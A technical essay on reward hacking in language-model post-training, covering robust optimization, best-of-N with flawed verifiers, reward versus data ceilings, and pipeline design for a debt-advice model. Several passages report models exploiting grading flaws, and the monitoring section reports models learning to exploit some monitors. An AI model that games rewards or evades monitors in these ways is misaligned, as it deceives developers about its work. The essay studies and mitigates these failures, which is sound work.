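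Developers can train a policy to do well under every true reward they consider plausible, instead of relying on a single proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the true reward has a known correlation, ρ, with the proxy under a reference policy. Many rewards meet this condition, and the method maximizes the lowest average reward the policy would get under any of them.

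Let P be the policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the reference policy's average. If the new policy writes only outputs that the reference policy could also write, its true reward improves by at least

ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²)

in standard deviations of the true reward. Here χ² measures how far the policy has moved. For each kind of output, take the change in its share, square it, divide by the original share, and add up the results. The first term is the gain that the correlation guarantees. The second is the most that the rest of the true reward, which the proxy doesn't track, could take away.

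In the example with three kinds of page, suppose again that a working page's true value equals its score for looks and a broken page's true value is zero. Under the starting policy, true value and looks have a correlation of about 0.18. The formula gives −0.26 for the policy at λ = 5, which corresponds to a fall in mean true value from 0.48 to 0.42. Mean true value does fall by exactly this amount, so worst-case training would have rejected that policy.

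It would also reject the best policy, which writes only attractive working pages and has a true value of 0.80. The formula gives −0.99 for this policy because the proxy is also consistent with a different true reward, under which attractive pages are worth little and striking ones are worth a lot. The policy with the best guarantee writes attractive working pages two thirds of the time and striking broken pages the rest. Its true value is 0.53, which is better than the starting policy's but far below 0.80. A program that operated the pages would show which of the two rewards was right, making this much caution unnecessary.

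Liu and colleagues tested the method in five settings, including simulations of traffic control and an epidemic. It gave better worst-case results than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which penalizes distance from the reference policy, and its true rewards were competitive. But developers rarely know the correlation, so Liu and colleagues trained policies with several values for it and kept the policy with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across settings. The method also needs a second neural network to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference policy, and this network can miss rare behavior that the reference policy never shows.

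A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and trains against the worst plausible weights. This comes closest to the problem of setting weights for a page reward. The variant did best when the worst case was limited to the features used in training. It did worse when the researchers tested it with rewards that included features missing from training, so allowing for uncertain weights doesn't protect a quality that no term measures.

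## Does the reward or the data set the limit?

If no term in the reward measures a quality, developers may hope to recover it with more training data. CogEvol's developers tried this by adding game prompts, and the games got worse. A general argument suggests that attempts of this kind will usually fail:

1. When training includes a KL penalty, the starting policy, the reward and the strength of the penalty determine which policy is optimal.
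2. More prompts of the same kind bring the trained policy closer to the optimal one, but don't change which one is optimal.
3. Therefore, if the optimal policy lacks a quality, more prompts of the same kind can't restore it.

A quality's ceiling is the level it approaches as training continues with the base model, reward and method fixed. A shorter version of the argument is that the reward sets the ceiling and the data don't, but the argument covers only one kind of data, the prompts for reinforcement learning. Developers also use data to train the starting policy and, often, the reward itself.

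### What more prompts leave unchanged

The number of prompts doesn't appear in the formula for the optimal policy, π_λ, where λ is the inverse of the penalty's strength. In the earlier example with three kinds of page, 30% of the optimal policy's pages work at λ = 10, whether developers train on a thousand prompts or a million. A run with few prompts might end while the share of working pages is still close to its starting value of 90%, in which case adding prompts would make the pages worse.

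The formula treats each prompt separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so changing the mix of prompts can change the policy. The argument therefore applies only to prompts of the same kind.

Without a KL penalty, many policies may be optimal. If two outputs tie for the highest reward, a policy can divide its probability between them in any way and still be optimal. The policy that training reaches then depends on the starting point, the method and the prompts.

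### Choosing the best of N outputs

A simpler form of optimization shows how much a flawed reward costs. Suppose a model writes N outputs for a prompt, and developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. Let P be the proxy score and G the true quality, both scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove that if P and G are jointly normal with correlation ρ, then

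E[G of the chosen output] = ρ × E[highest of N draws of P]

The proof splits true quality into two parts, G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) × Z, where Z is a standard normal variable independent of P. The output is chosen using only P, so Z still averages zero for the chosen output, and that output's average true quality is ρ times its average P.

The highest of 4,096 draws averages about 3.63 standard deviations above the mean. At ρ = 0.5, the true gain is therefore 1.81 standard deviations, which a perfect check would achieve with 17 or 18 outputs. The proxy would need about two million outputs to match a perfect check with 100. Reddy M and Karmakar also give a shortcut for large N, in which a proxy needs N^(1/ρ²) outputs to match a perfect check with N. The shortcut exaggerates the proxy's disadvantage at this scale, because it equates 4,096 outputs chosen by the proxy with only 8 chosen by a perfect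 check.

In this model, a flawed reward slows progress but doesn't stop it as long as ρ is positive. True quality keeps rising with N, roughly in proportion to the square root of log N. If G instead stands for an omitted property such as playability, and ρ is negative, the same formula gives a steady decline in G as N grows. Applying the procedure to more prompts changes neither ρ nor the average gain per prompt.

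### Rare, large errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains why normally distributed errors can't account for true quality rising and then falling. If the proxy equals a normally distributed true quality plus an independent normal error, a higher proxy score always implies a higher expected quality. True quality did fall in the experiments, so either the errors had a different distribution or something other than random error was involved.

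Errors can instead have heavy tails, which means that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. A simple example shows the effect of rare, large errors. Suppose the score equals the true quality, except that one output in 1,000, whatever its quality, gets an undeserved bonus of 10. The correlation between score and quality is still about 0.95. The average quality of the chosen output, in standard deviations above the mean, is:

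| Outputs to choose from | Perfect check | Check with rare errors |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 4,096 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

An output with the bonus seldom appears among 16 outputs, but at least one almost always appears among 4,096, and one of these gets the highest score. Because the bonus has a fixed size, quality eventually starts rising again as developers choose among more and more outputs that all have it. If the errors instead have no maximum size and truly heavy tails, the output with the largest error nearly always scores highest, and the gain in quality shrinks towards zero.

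Most of the rewards discussed so far run from 0 to 1, so their errors are bounded. They can still fail in the same way if the outputs they overrate get the highest scores, as the striking but broken pages did in the earlier example.

Reddy M and Karmakar tested selection on short programs in a language with six operations. A program's true quality was the share of eight test cases it passed. When they chose programs by running them, quality rose from 0.08 with one candidate to 0.83 with 2,048. They also trained a simple model to predict quality from which operations a program contained. When they chose by its predictions, quality peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, while the predicted quality kept rising.

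Correlation alone predicted these losses poorly. In a larger version of the test, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the perfect check's gain at 4,096 candidates. Language-model judges on real programming problems had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 74% of the gain at 32 candidates. The judges estimated quality poorly overall but were good at picking out the best programs.

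### Data can improve the reward

A preference model learns from comparisons between outputs, so more comparisons can make the reward itself more accurate. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022. They let a preference model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human raters and used its verdicts to train smaller ones, which served as proxies. They then optimized against the proxies and scored the results with the large model. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward followed these curves:

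Best of n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly further optimization slows and then reverses that rise. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs. The team chose this curve from results with up to 1,000 outputs, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

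With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced the decline. Four passes over the same comparisons left the true reward unchanged, while one pass over four times as many raised it substantially. A KL penalty only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

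They couldn't find a simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their model assumes that each possible response has an independent, normally distributed quality. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. Even someone who knew which of those responses was best could gain no more than the highest of 2M normal draws, which grows as the square root of log M. The KL limit separately caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. The smaller cap applies, so more comparisons don't help a policy that can't move far enough to use them, and letting the policy move further is useless or harmful without enough comparisons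 to guide it. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K in line with log M.

To test the rule, they trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true reward that best-of-N selection reached on new prompts. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But log M explained 99.0%, too close to √log M for this test to distinguish between them. With the larger proxies, √log M fitted slightly better than log M.

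By this rule, returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling its value at 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The test involved no reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model, so the rule may not hold for a policy that changes during training.

In both studies, the model that stood in for human raters also defined true quality, so more comparisons brought the proxy closer to true quality. More preference data can correct a reward's errors about what raters observe, but it can't add information about what they never see. If people compare screenshots of games, more comparisons will produce a better predictor of which screenshots people like, but the predictor still won't measure whether the games work.

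New labels can add that missing information if they come from running the outputs. Reddy M and Karmakar trained a policy with GRPO against a fixed reward model, and the quality of its programs, measured by running them, fell by 90% while the reward model's score rose. When they kept updating the reward model with execution results for a tenth of the data, the policy's final quality was six times as high as with the fixed one. Updating it with the same number of labels from a language-model judge worked less well.

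### More prompts for the policy

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily during training, while scores on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly at first and then almost leveled off. This fits the ceiling argument. But the researchers tracked the scores during training instead of comparing separate runs with more and fewer prompts, so the plateau could reflect the length of training as well as the reward.

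Using a larger reward model helped somewhat more than drawing more outputs per prompt. The policy averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks before reinforcement learning and 52.3% after training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four outputs per prompt. Drawing sixteen outputs instead raised the average to 53.0%, while using a 32-billion-parameter reward model with four outputs raised it to 53.5%. These differences are small, but Hou and colleagues found that the reward model, unlike the policy, kept improving with more data, especially when they added new questions instead of more solutions to the same ones.

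Larger policies gained less from the same reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for one with 200 billion. The reward model may have been less useful for training the stronger policies, but those policies may also have had less room to improve on these tests.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test at ByteDance, described in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added five million prompts to an original set of one million, but overall performance didn't improve. It peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

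For most tasks, the reward came from a model that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, where 0.5 meant the two were equally good. The policy's answers scored above 0.5 on about 90% of the new prompts, but the researchers read them and found that many exploited the reward and were worse than the reference. Keeping only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores did help, raising a 150-billion-parameter model's score on the harder of two test sets from 34.0 to 35.1. Starting the training with programming and mathematics brought the score to 35.4, and human evaluators also preferred the model trained with both changes. In tests on a smaller model, keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts did worse than keeping 10%.

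The choice of prompts therefore changed the outcome even though the reward stayed the same. This contradicts the slogan that only the reward matters, but not the argument behind it, because the selected prompts were of a different kind. A reward can be accurate on some prompts and easy to exploit on others. Dropping the prompts where it is easy to exploit reduces the influence of its errors without correcting them.

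The same study gives some of the clearest evidence that the reward matters. Performance on tasks scored by programs, for example by running code, improved throughout training. On tasks where the reward model had a known correct answer as a reference, performance improved until about step 2,800. On the remaining tasks, where the reference was the best of several answers from an earlier model, it improved until about step 2,100 and then fell. The tasks differed in other ways too, but performance improved for longer where the reward was harder to exploit.

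### When the starting model sets the limit

*CogEvol* concludes that "base capability, not update count, sets the ceiling". The developers gave two 27-billion-parameter base models, Qwen3.8 and the older Qwen3.6, identical SFT with the same data and 13,421 updates. On slides, Qwen3.8 scored 79.5 and Qwen3.6 scored 67.7.

This comparison shows that the base model matters, but it can't rule out that the number of updates matters too, because both models received the same number. Much of the gap may come from formatting. The newer model's slides followed the required format 99.2% of the time, and the older model's 85.8%. If slides in the wrong format scored zero, the correctly formatted ones averaged about 80 for the newer model and 79 for the older one. The best later version of the older model, which had different SFT data and its own reinforcement learning, reached 81.4, compared with 84.8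 for the newer model after reinforcement learning on slides. So the older base was still behind, but by much less than the first comparison suggests.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they improve with further training. The researchers took copies of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its original training, and trained each with reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems. Two copies each solved 3.5% of the problems beforehand. With the same reward for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

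They also gave some copies random rewards, which did not depend on whether an answer was correct. A copy from the end of pre-training gained 79.5 points on average with correct rewards and 4.3 with random ones. A slightly later copy, which had begun training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, gained 26.8 points on average with random rewards. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, up from 13.5%.

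The theory of the optimal policy doesn't predict this. A random reward has the same average for every output, so with any KL penalty the optimal policy is the starting policy. In practice, a limited number of noisy updates can move the policy far from it. Mao and colleagues suggest that some of these updates happen to reinforce useful behavior that the model could already produce. When they trained two copies on the same outputs with the same random rewards, the later copy gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9, so the quality of the outputs can't fully explain the difference.

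Random rewards improve models unreliably. Among the twelve later copies, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three gained more than 10. The effect also depends on the model family. *Spurious Rewards*, the paper by Shao and colleagues that first drew attention to the effect, reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by about 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards, but often gave no gain in Llama and OLMo models. The OLMo copies improved on newly generated problems, so the suggestion by some researchers that Qwen had seen the test problems before can't be the whole explanation.

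A model may also need very few prompts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single, carefully chosen problem raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6%. A set of about 1,200 problems that included this one gave the same score, so the number of problems wasn't the limit there. But much of the ability may already have been present before this training, so results like these make it risky to credit the reward with everything a model gains in reinforcement learning.

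*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) describes the opposite case, where the reward is accurate and the SFT examples set the limit. The models write programs that transform grids of colored cells by combining operations from a set of 119, and running a program shows whether it is right. Before SFT, the models solved none of the tasks that require two operations, even with 64 attempts per task.

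The results depended on whether the examples really needed two operations. Flipping a grid horizontally and then vertically doesn't, because a single half-turn has the same effect. The test cases shown with each example also had to rule out simpler programs. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 18.3% of new two-operation tasks within 64 attempts when the examples met both conditions, and 0.1% when they met neither. With 250 examples that met both conditions, the share rose to 33.6%, while nearly doubling the number of one-operation examples achieved almost nothing.

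GRPO couldn't make up for missing examples. A model that had seen only one-operation examples still solved no two-operation tasks after reinforcement learning, presumably because it never wrote a correct program for the reward to reinforce. For models that had seen suitable examples, GRPO added 2.1 points at 64 attempts and nothing at 256 or more. It didn't help them solve tasks with three or four operations, but adding 500 three-operation examples to SFT raised success on three-operation tasks from 1.0% to 10.6%. These results come from a workshop poster about an artificial programming language, and the full paper and code aren't yet public, so it's too early to assume the same limits hold for ordinary programming or writing.

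### Estimating where training will level off

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) estimates ceilings by fitting a curve to the course of training:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation used so far, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the level the curve approaches. B sets how steeply the curve rises, and C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The researchers used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to compare training methods and called the best combination ScaleRL.

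Many choices, such as how to normalize advantages and how to order the prompts, mainly affected how fast the score rose. Others changed A, the level it approached. For example, calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The reward and the amount of data stayed the same, so the training method also partly determines the limit.

These curves describe the share of new problems that a model answers correctly, which is also what the reward measures. Developers can use them to see that more computation will soon stop raising the reward, but not to predict the level an omitted property will reach. Fitting a similar curve to a held-out measure might allow that prediction, but a curve of this kind moves in only one direction, so it would miss a quality that first rises and then falls.

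### Reward and model size together

In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the reward, the kind of data and the size of the model in the same set of experiments. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward looked only at the form of the output and strongly favored refusing. Another also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A much larger model then judged how often the trained models' outputs exploited the reward:

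| Model size (parameters) | Form only, clear cases | Reference answer, clear cases | Reference answer, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 15.8% |

For the smallest model, using the better reward lowered the rate by 17 points, and using clear cases instead of ambiguous ones lowered it by about 5. With the form-only reward, the rate was 42.6% for clear cases and 48.1% for ambiguous ones, and the difference was about the same with the better reward. So the two effects were roughly independent for this model.

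Yao and colleagues conclude that larger models and better rewards complement each other and that neither is enough alone. Which seems more important depends on the measure. The largest model exploited the worse reward less often (18.3%) than the smallest model exploited the better one (25.5%). But reinforcement learning with the worse reward lowered the largest model's average quality by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale, while the better reward raised the smallest model's by 0.21. At every size, average quality rose with the better reward and fell with the worse one. Even with the better reward, the largest model gave a worse answer than it had before reinforcement learning in 26.4% of cases.

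Adding more information to the reward sometimes backfired. When the researchers also rewarded answers for mentioning visual evidence, which they checked by keyword, the rate of exploitation rose by 2 to 3 points at every size. On questions about charts, a reward that used a model to check the evidence lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. The researchers attribute the difference to how reliable the check was, but the tasks also differed. All the results come from one family of models and rely mainly on a model's judgment.

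### A narrower claim, and how to test it

Together, these results support a conditional version of the ceiling argument. More prompts of the same kind won't restore a quality if training is already close to its ceiling and the highest-scoring outputs tend to lack that quality. A better reward can then help if the policy already writes some outputs with that quality. If it writes none, developers need better SFT examples or a stronger base model. If a learned reward is inaccurate because it was trained on too few comparisons, collecting more comparisons can improve it.

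Developers can find out which case they are in by training four versions of a model from the same checkpoint, one for each combination of two rewards and two amounts of data. The table gives invented scores for three possible situations on a held-out measure, such as the percentage of games that people can play.

| What limits the model | Old reward, original data | Old reward, more data | New reward, original data | New reward, more data |
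|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 30 | 28 | 60 | 61 |
| Data | 30 | 50 | 31 | 51 |
| Both | 30 | 32 | 36 | 60 |

In the last row, neither change affects the score much alone, but together they raise it by 30 points. A developer who tested them separately would conclude that neither was worth making.

CogEvol reports something close to three of the four versions. The missing one is training with the new reward on few game prompts, so the results can't show whether the extra prompts helped once the reward could detect broken games.

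Detecting whether the two changes reinforce each other takes more testing than detecting the effect of one, because the calculation combines four averages instead of two. If scores for single games have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, and each version writes 60 games, the estimate has a standard error of about 6.5 points. An effect smaller than about 13 points could easily be chance. Testing 240 games per version would halve the error, but only repeating the training would show how much results vary between runs.

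The experiment also has to separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. If every version gets the same number of updates, those with less data will repeat each prompt more often, and the comparison will measure what new prompts add beyond repetition. But a fixed number of updates may stop some versions well before their ceilings, so developers would also need to continue each run until the held-out measure levels off or starts to fall. If the score is near zero in all four versions, the policy may never produce the quality, and a useful next test would keep both rewards and change the SFT examples.

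## Designing a pipeline around what the reward misses

Suppose a company is building a model for a debt-advice charity. The model will write web calculators, such as one that shows how long a loan will take to repay, and letters to creditors. The company plans to fine-tune a base model on good examples and then use reinforcement learning. The company should first decide what to measure, because a quality that nobody has written down is unlikely to get a reward term or a test.

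### An inventory of qualities

For each quality, the company records which stage should teach it, which reward term depends on it and which held-out measure will check it.

| Quality | Taught by | Reward term | Held-out measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator responds | SFT and reinforcement learning | Executable probe with a gate | Advisers use 50 pages by hand |
| Figures are right | Reinforcement learning | Tests with known results | New cases that an adviser works out |
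| Page looks clear | SFT and reinforcement learning | Screenshot judge | Clients choose between two pages |
| Letter covers the case | SFT and reinforcement learning | Rubric | Advisers rate letters without the rubric |
| Letter is true | SFT | A few rubric criteria | An adviser checks every claim |
| Letter is short | SFT | None | Word count |
| Letter asks for missing facts | SFT | None | Requests with a key fact removed |
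| Page keeps personal data private | SFT | None | Log of network traffic |
| Letter and calculator agree | None | None | Advisers compare both for one client |

A reward that scores one output at a time cannot cover the last row. CogEvol's developers describe a similar gap, in which the pages of a course can drift apart in theme even when each page is good. They expect to need information about the whole course to prevent this.

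Complaints are a good source for such a list. The Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon*, used a judge model to label 535,737 exchanges between software engineers and a coding assistant. Apart from opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' messages were negative and 3.5% were positive, because people usually move on when the assistant gets something right. Mistakes in carrying out the task made up 56.6% of complaints, and misunderstood requests made up 21.1%. But users complain only about what they notice. A client can't see that a calculator sends their income to another company, so the charity also needs someone who knows what can go wrong.

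Four of the nine qualities have no reward term, and each needs a check before training starts. The company can sample a few hundred letters from the fine-tuned model, score them with the planned reward, and compare the average scores of letters with and without the quality. Suppose letters average 0.55 when the model asks for a missing fact and 0.63 when it guesses. By the covariance rule, training will at first make the model guess more often.

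The covariance can change sign later in training, so the company should also sample, say, 64 letters for each request and look at the highest-scoring one. If 30% of all letters ask for missing facts but only 5% of the top-scoring ones do, strong optimization will probably remove most of the habit. The company can then add a reward term before training. If it can't find a good one, it should at least decide how far the quality may fall before it stops training.

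### Checking the tasks and the graders

Some training tasks are faulty from the start. The Qwen team builds coding tasks from real changes to open-source projects and grades the results with the projects' own tests. One task had a two-word description, but its tests also checked features the description never mentioned. Another task's tests accepted only a message containing a spelling mistake. Tests like these reject correct programs, and tests can also be too lenient and accept incorrect ones.

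The team therefore built an agent that explores each project, runs commands, reads the tests and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. On tasks that people had labeled, one version had F1 scores of 91 out of 100 for judging clarity and 81 for judging the match. F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses. Reinforcement learning on the filtered tasks gave better results on two outside benchmarks and about the same on a third.

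Tasks the model never solved were much more often faulty than tasks it usually solved. Shen and colleagues successfully selected training prompts by low scores, but without a filter for faulty tasks, this method could fill the training set with impossible ones. The debt-advice company could select such a task if a request gave an annual interest rate and the test assumed a monthly one.

The graders need testing too. The company can damage good outputs on purpose, for example by disconnecting a slider, changing a figure in a letter or padding the letter with repeated sentences. The disconnected slider and the wrong figure should lower the reward, and the padding shouldn't raise it. If breaking the slider doesn't change the reward, the reward misses that fault, even if the inventory lists it as covered.

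The Qwen team used another method to test an agent that grades whole software projects. The team collected up to four attempts by different models at each of 104 tasks, and compared the agent's scores with the results of the projects' original tests. Early versions of the agent often read the code without running it, or tested single functions in programs that didn't start. Some repaired the program before grading it, or excused failed tests. As the team rewrote the instructions, the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best attempt rose from 57.9% to 67.4%.

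A longer set of rules lowered agreement from 67.4% to 59.6%, which the team takes as a sign that too much detail overwhelms the model. But with only about 100 tasks, the eight-point difference could be due to chance, and Kendall's rank correlation, another measure of agreement, barely changed (0.473 before and 0.471 after). The team also chose the best instructions using the same tasks on which it reported results, so the 67.4% is probably a little too high.

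A grader that is good enough to filter examples for SFT may not be good enough to provide the reward for GRPO, which depends on comparing attempts at the same task. The team tried two models as graders. The first picked the best attempt 67.3% of the time and the second 54.5%, so the first is the safer choice for a reward. Either could filter SFT examples, because the attempts each rated 8 or higher were about equally good, with average test scores of 0.595 and 0.611.

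### Which outputs the experts should label

Advisers' time is expensive, so the company must choose which letters they grade when it checks its judge. A random sample of the current model's letters can be misleading, because a judge can agree with advisers on nearly all of them and still overrate a rare kind that training will make common.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* proposes a different choice, called envelope sampling. Let h be the experts' score and r the judge's score after developers have corrected it with the labels. Training against r instead of h costs at most

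(λ/2) × C × Var(h − r)

where the variance measures the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that the experts labeled, and λ is the optimization pressure. C is large when some possible trained policy writes an output often but the labeling sample seldom includes it. The formula measures the cost after subtracting the KL penalty.

To keep C small, the method starts with every policy that training might produce if the true reward is fairly close to the current judge. It gives each output the highest probability any of these policies gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In practice, developers train a trial policy against the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and keep its rarer outputs at a higher rate than its common ones.

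The paper proves how many labels this can save in a simplified case with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. Each label corrects the judge's score only for the output labeled. When K is 100 and bad outputs make up 0.1% of what the starting policy writes, labeling 71,000 of that policy's outputs still leaves a 95% chance that at least 11% of outputs will be bad after training. With envelope sampling, about 1,500 labels are enough for a 95% chance of correcting the judge's error on every bad output.

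A real correction, such as clearer instructions for the judge, usually affects many similar outputs, so the saving should be smaller. Developers also usually can't verify that the true reward is close to the judge. But in the paper's experiments with clinical notes and a controlled test of flattery, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with samples from the starting model didn't. The debt-advice company could use a simple version of this method by training briefly against its judge, then having advisers grade the resulting letters.

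### One task after another, or both together

The company also has to decide whether to train on letters and calculators in turn or together. CogEvol's developers tried both schedules with their 4-billion-parameter model. In the mixed run, half the prompts in each batch were for slides and half for pages, and a router sent each output to the right reward. GRPO compares outputs only within a prompt, so the two rewards didn't need the same scale. The scores in *CogEvol* were:

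| Training | Slides | Pages | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.8 | 52.8 | 48.0 |
| Slides, then pages | 75.1 | 61.7 | 54.5 |
| Slides and pages mixed | 74.1 | 59.0 | 53.6 |

In the serial run, the slide score reached 76.8 before the page stage lowered it to 75.1. The developers say the mixed run had no such loss from forgetting, but this is partly true by definition, because a run with one stage has no earlier stage's score to compare against. The serial model still finished ahead on both tasks, and people who compared 100 pages side by side preferred its pages. The developers released the serial version and recommend mixing when resources are limited.

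The serial schedule's lead isn't conclusive. If single pages have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, the 2.7-point gap on pages has a standard error of about 1.6. The one-point gap on slides, from 120 topics, could easily be noise. Each schedule also had only one run. The debt-advice company could reasonably train in series, test the letters before and after the calculator stage, and add some letter requests to that stage if the letters get worse.

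### Monitoring how the model gets its results

Tests on a finished program don't show how a model produced it, so the Qwen team also monitored its coding agents for shortcuts. With the monitor, the share of solutions that passed with a detected shortcut fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share of clean solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The share of all attempts with a shortcut, whether or not they passed, fell from 37.8% to 1.3%.

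In the paper's introduction, the team credits these gains to the task filter and the monitor together, but it compared training with and without the monitor, which doesn't measure what the filter adds. The final measurement also relied on the same monitor.

*Steering RL Training* avoids that problem by using a separate set of tests to decide whether a model cheated. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a deliberate flaw in the grading. Without a monitor, the trained model exploited the flaw in 79% of its answers. They then compared two ways of using a monitor, with three runs each. One penalizes flagged answers, and the other, screening, leaves them out of the update.

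With a perfect monitor, the cheating rate fell to about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both versions also solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw. When the researchers made the monitor err at random, the penalty still prevented more cheating than screening did, but it harmed programming skill more.

Random errors in the monitor probably matter because they make cheating score higher than honest failure on problems the model can't solve, and this advantage grows as the monitor gets worse. The penalty equaled the reward for a correct answer, so both can be set to 1. With a perfect monitor, cheating and honest failure both score 0. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating averages 0.1 and honest failure −0.1. At 70%, the averages are 0.3 and −0.3, and correct answers average only 0.7 instead of 1.

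A monitor's accuracy alone doesn't predict the result, however. A classifier that read the model's internal activations was only 80% accurate during training, but using it with the penalty eliminated the cheating. The randomly degraded monitor was 90% accurate but left an average cheating rate of 15%, because the model learned to cheat in one of three runs. The researchers suggest the classifier may detect early signs of cheating. They also saw models learn to exploit flaws in some monitors, so the debt-advice company should have a person read some of the attempts its monitor passes.

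### How many cases a test needs

Small tests miss large losses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a pass rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

cases. For a fall from 50% to 40%, this gives 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384, and a slightly more exact formula gives 387, so about 390 is a sensible target. With 60 cases per model, the number of games in CogEvol's benchmark, only a fall of about 25 points is detectable with the same reliability.

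Giving both models the same requests can reduce the number needed. If their results on a request correlate at 0.5, about 190 requests are enough for a paired comparison. Verma's ranking of his models on a test of 36 samples changed when he expanded the test to 500.

If a test finds no failures in n cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. All 30 pages in CogEvol's second round of human testing opened, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

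The company needs enough cases for each type of output, because an average can hide a collapse in one of them. In CogEvol's larger model, the collapse in games under the old reward lowered the page average by 4.3 points, but gains on other pages raised it by 3.4. CogEvol's overall score hides even more because it averages pages and slides. The finished model led the old-reward version by 38.8 points on games but by only 2.0 overall.

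Suppose benefit calculators make up 5% of the charity's requests, and the share of them that work falls from 90% to 40% while every other type stays at 90%. The overall average falls from 90% to 87.5%. Detecting that change in the average would take about 2,500 requests per model, but testing 20 benefit calculators from each model would usually reveal the drop in their success rate.

If the charity uses six types of calculator, 390 of each make 2,340 pages. At the speed of CogEvol's scoring system, scoring them takes about 50 minutes per model. Because each type is tested separately, at least one will appear to have fallen significantly about 14% of the time even if nothing has changed, so the company should repeat any surprising result with new requests before acting on it. To measure how much the outcome varies between training runs, the company would have to repeat the training, because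 more requests can't show that variation.

### Finding the cause of a fall

Suppose advisers now complain that benefit calculators ignore the numbers they type in. The company should first rescore its saved checkpoints with a wider measure, one that includes typing numbers into the page. It might find that 90% of benefit calculators worked after SFT, 89% after the letter stage and 40% after the calculator stage. The pattern across checkpoints narrows down the cause:

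| Result | Likely cause | First repair |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint shows the quality, even in many attempts | Weak base model or missing examples | Better SFT examples, then a stronger base |
| The quality falls while the model trains on another task | Forgetting | Put the old task back into training |
| It falls while the model trains on this task, and breaking it on purpose doesn't change the reward | Omission | Add a reward term |
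| It falls while the model trains on this task, and the term for it disagrees with people | Faulty measurement | Repair the term |

Here the loss came during the calculator stage, which points to the reward. If disconnecting a typed field leaves the reward unchanged, the cause is that the reward omits whether typed fields work. The inventory listed an executable probe for responsiveness, but it operates only sliders and buttons.

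The company should then retrain from the checkpoint before the drop, changing the reward and the data separately and then together, as in the four-way comparison described earlier. If the calculators recover only with new data, the cause was probably forgetting or too few suitable prompts, not the reward.

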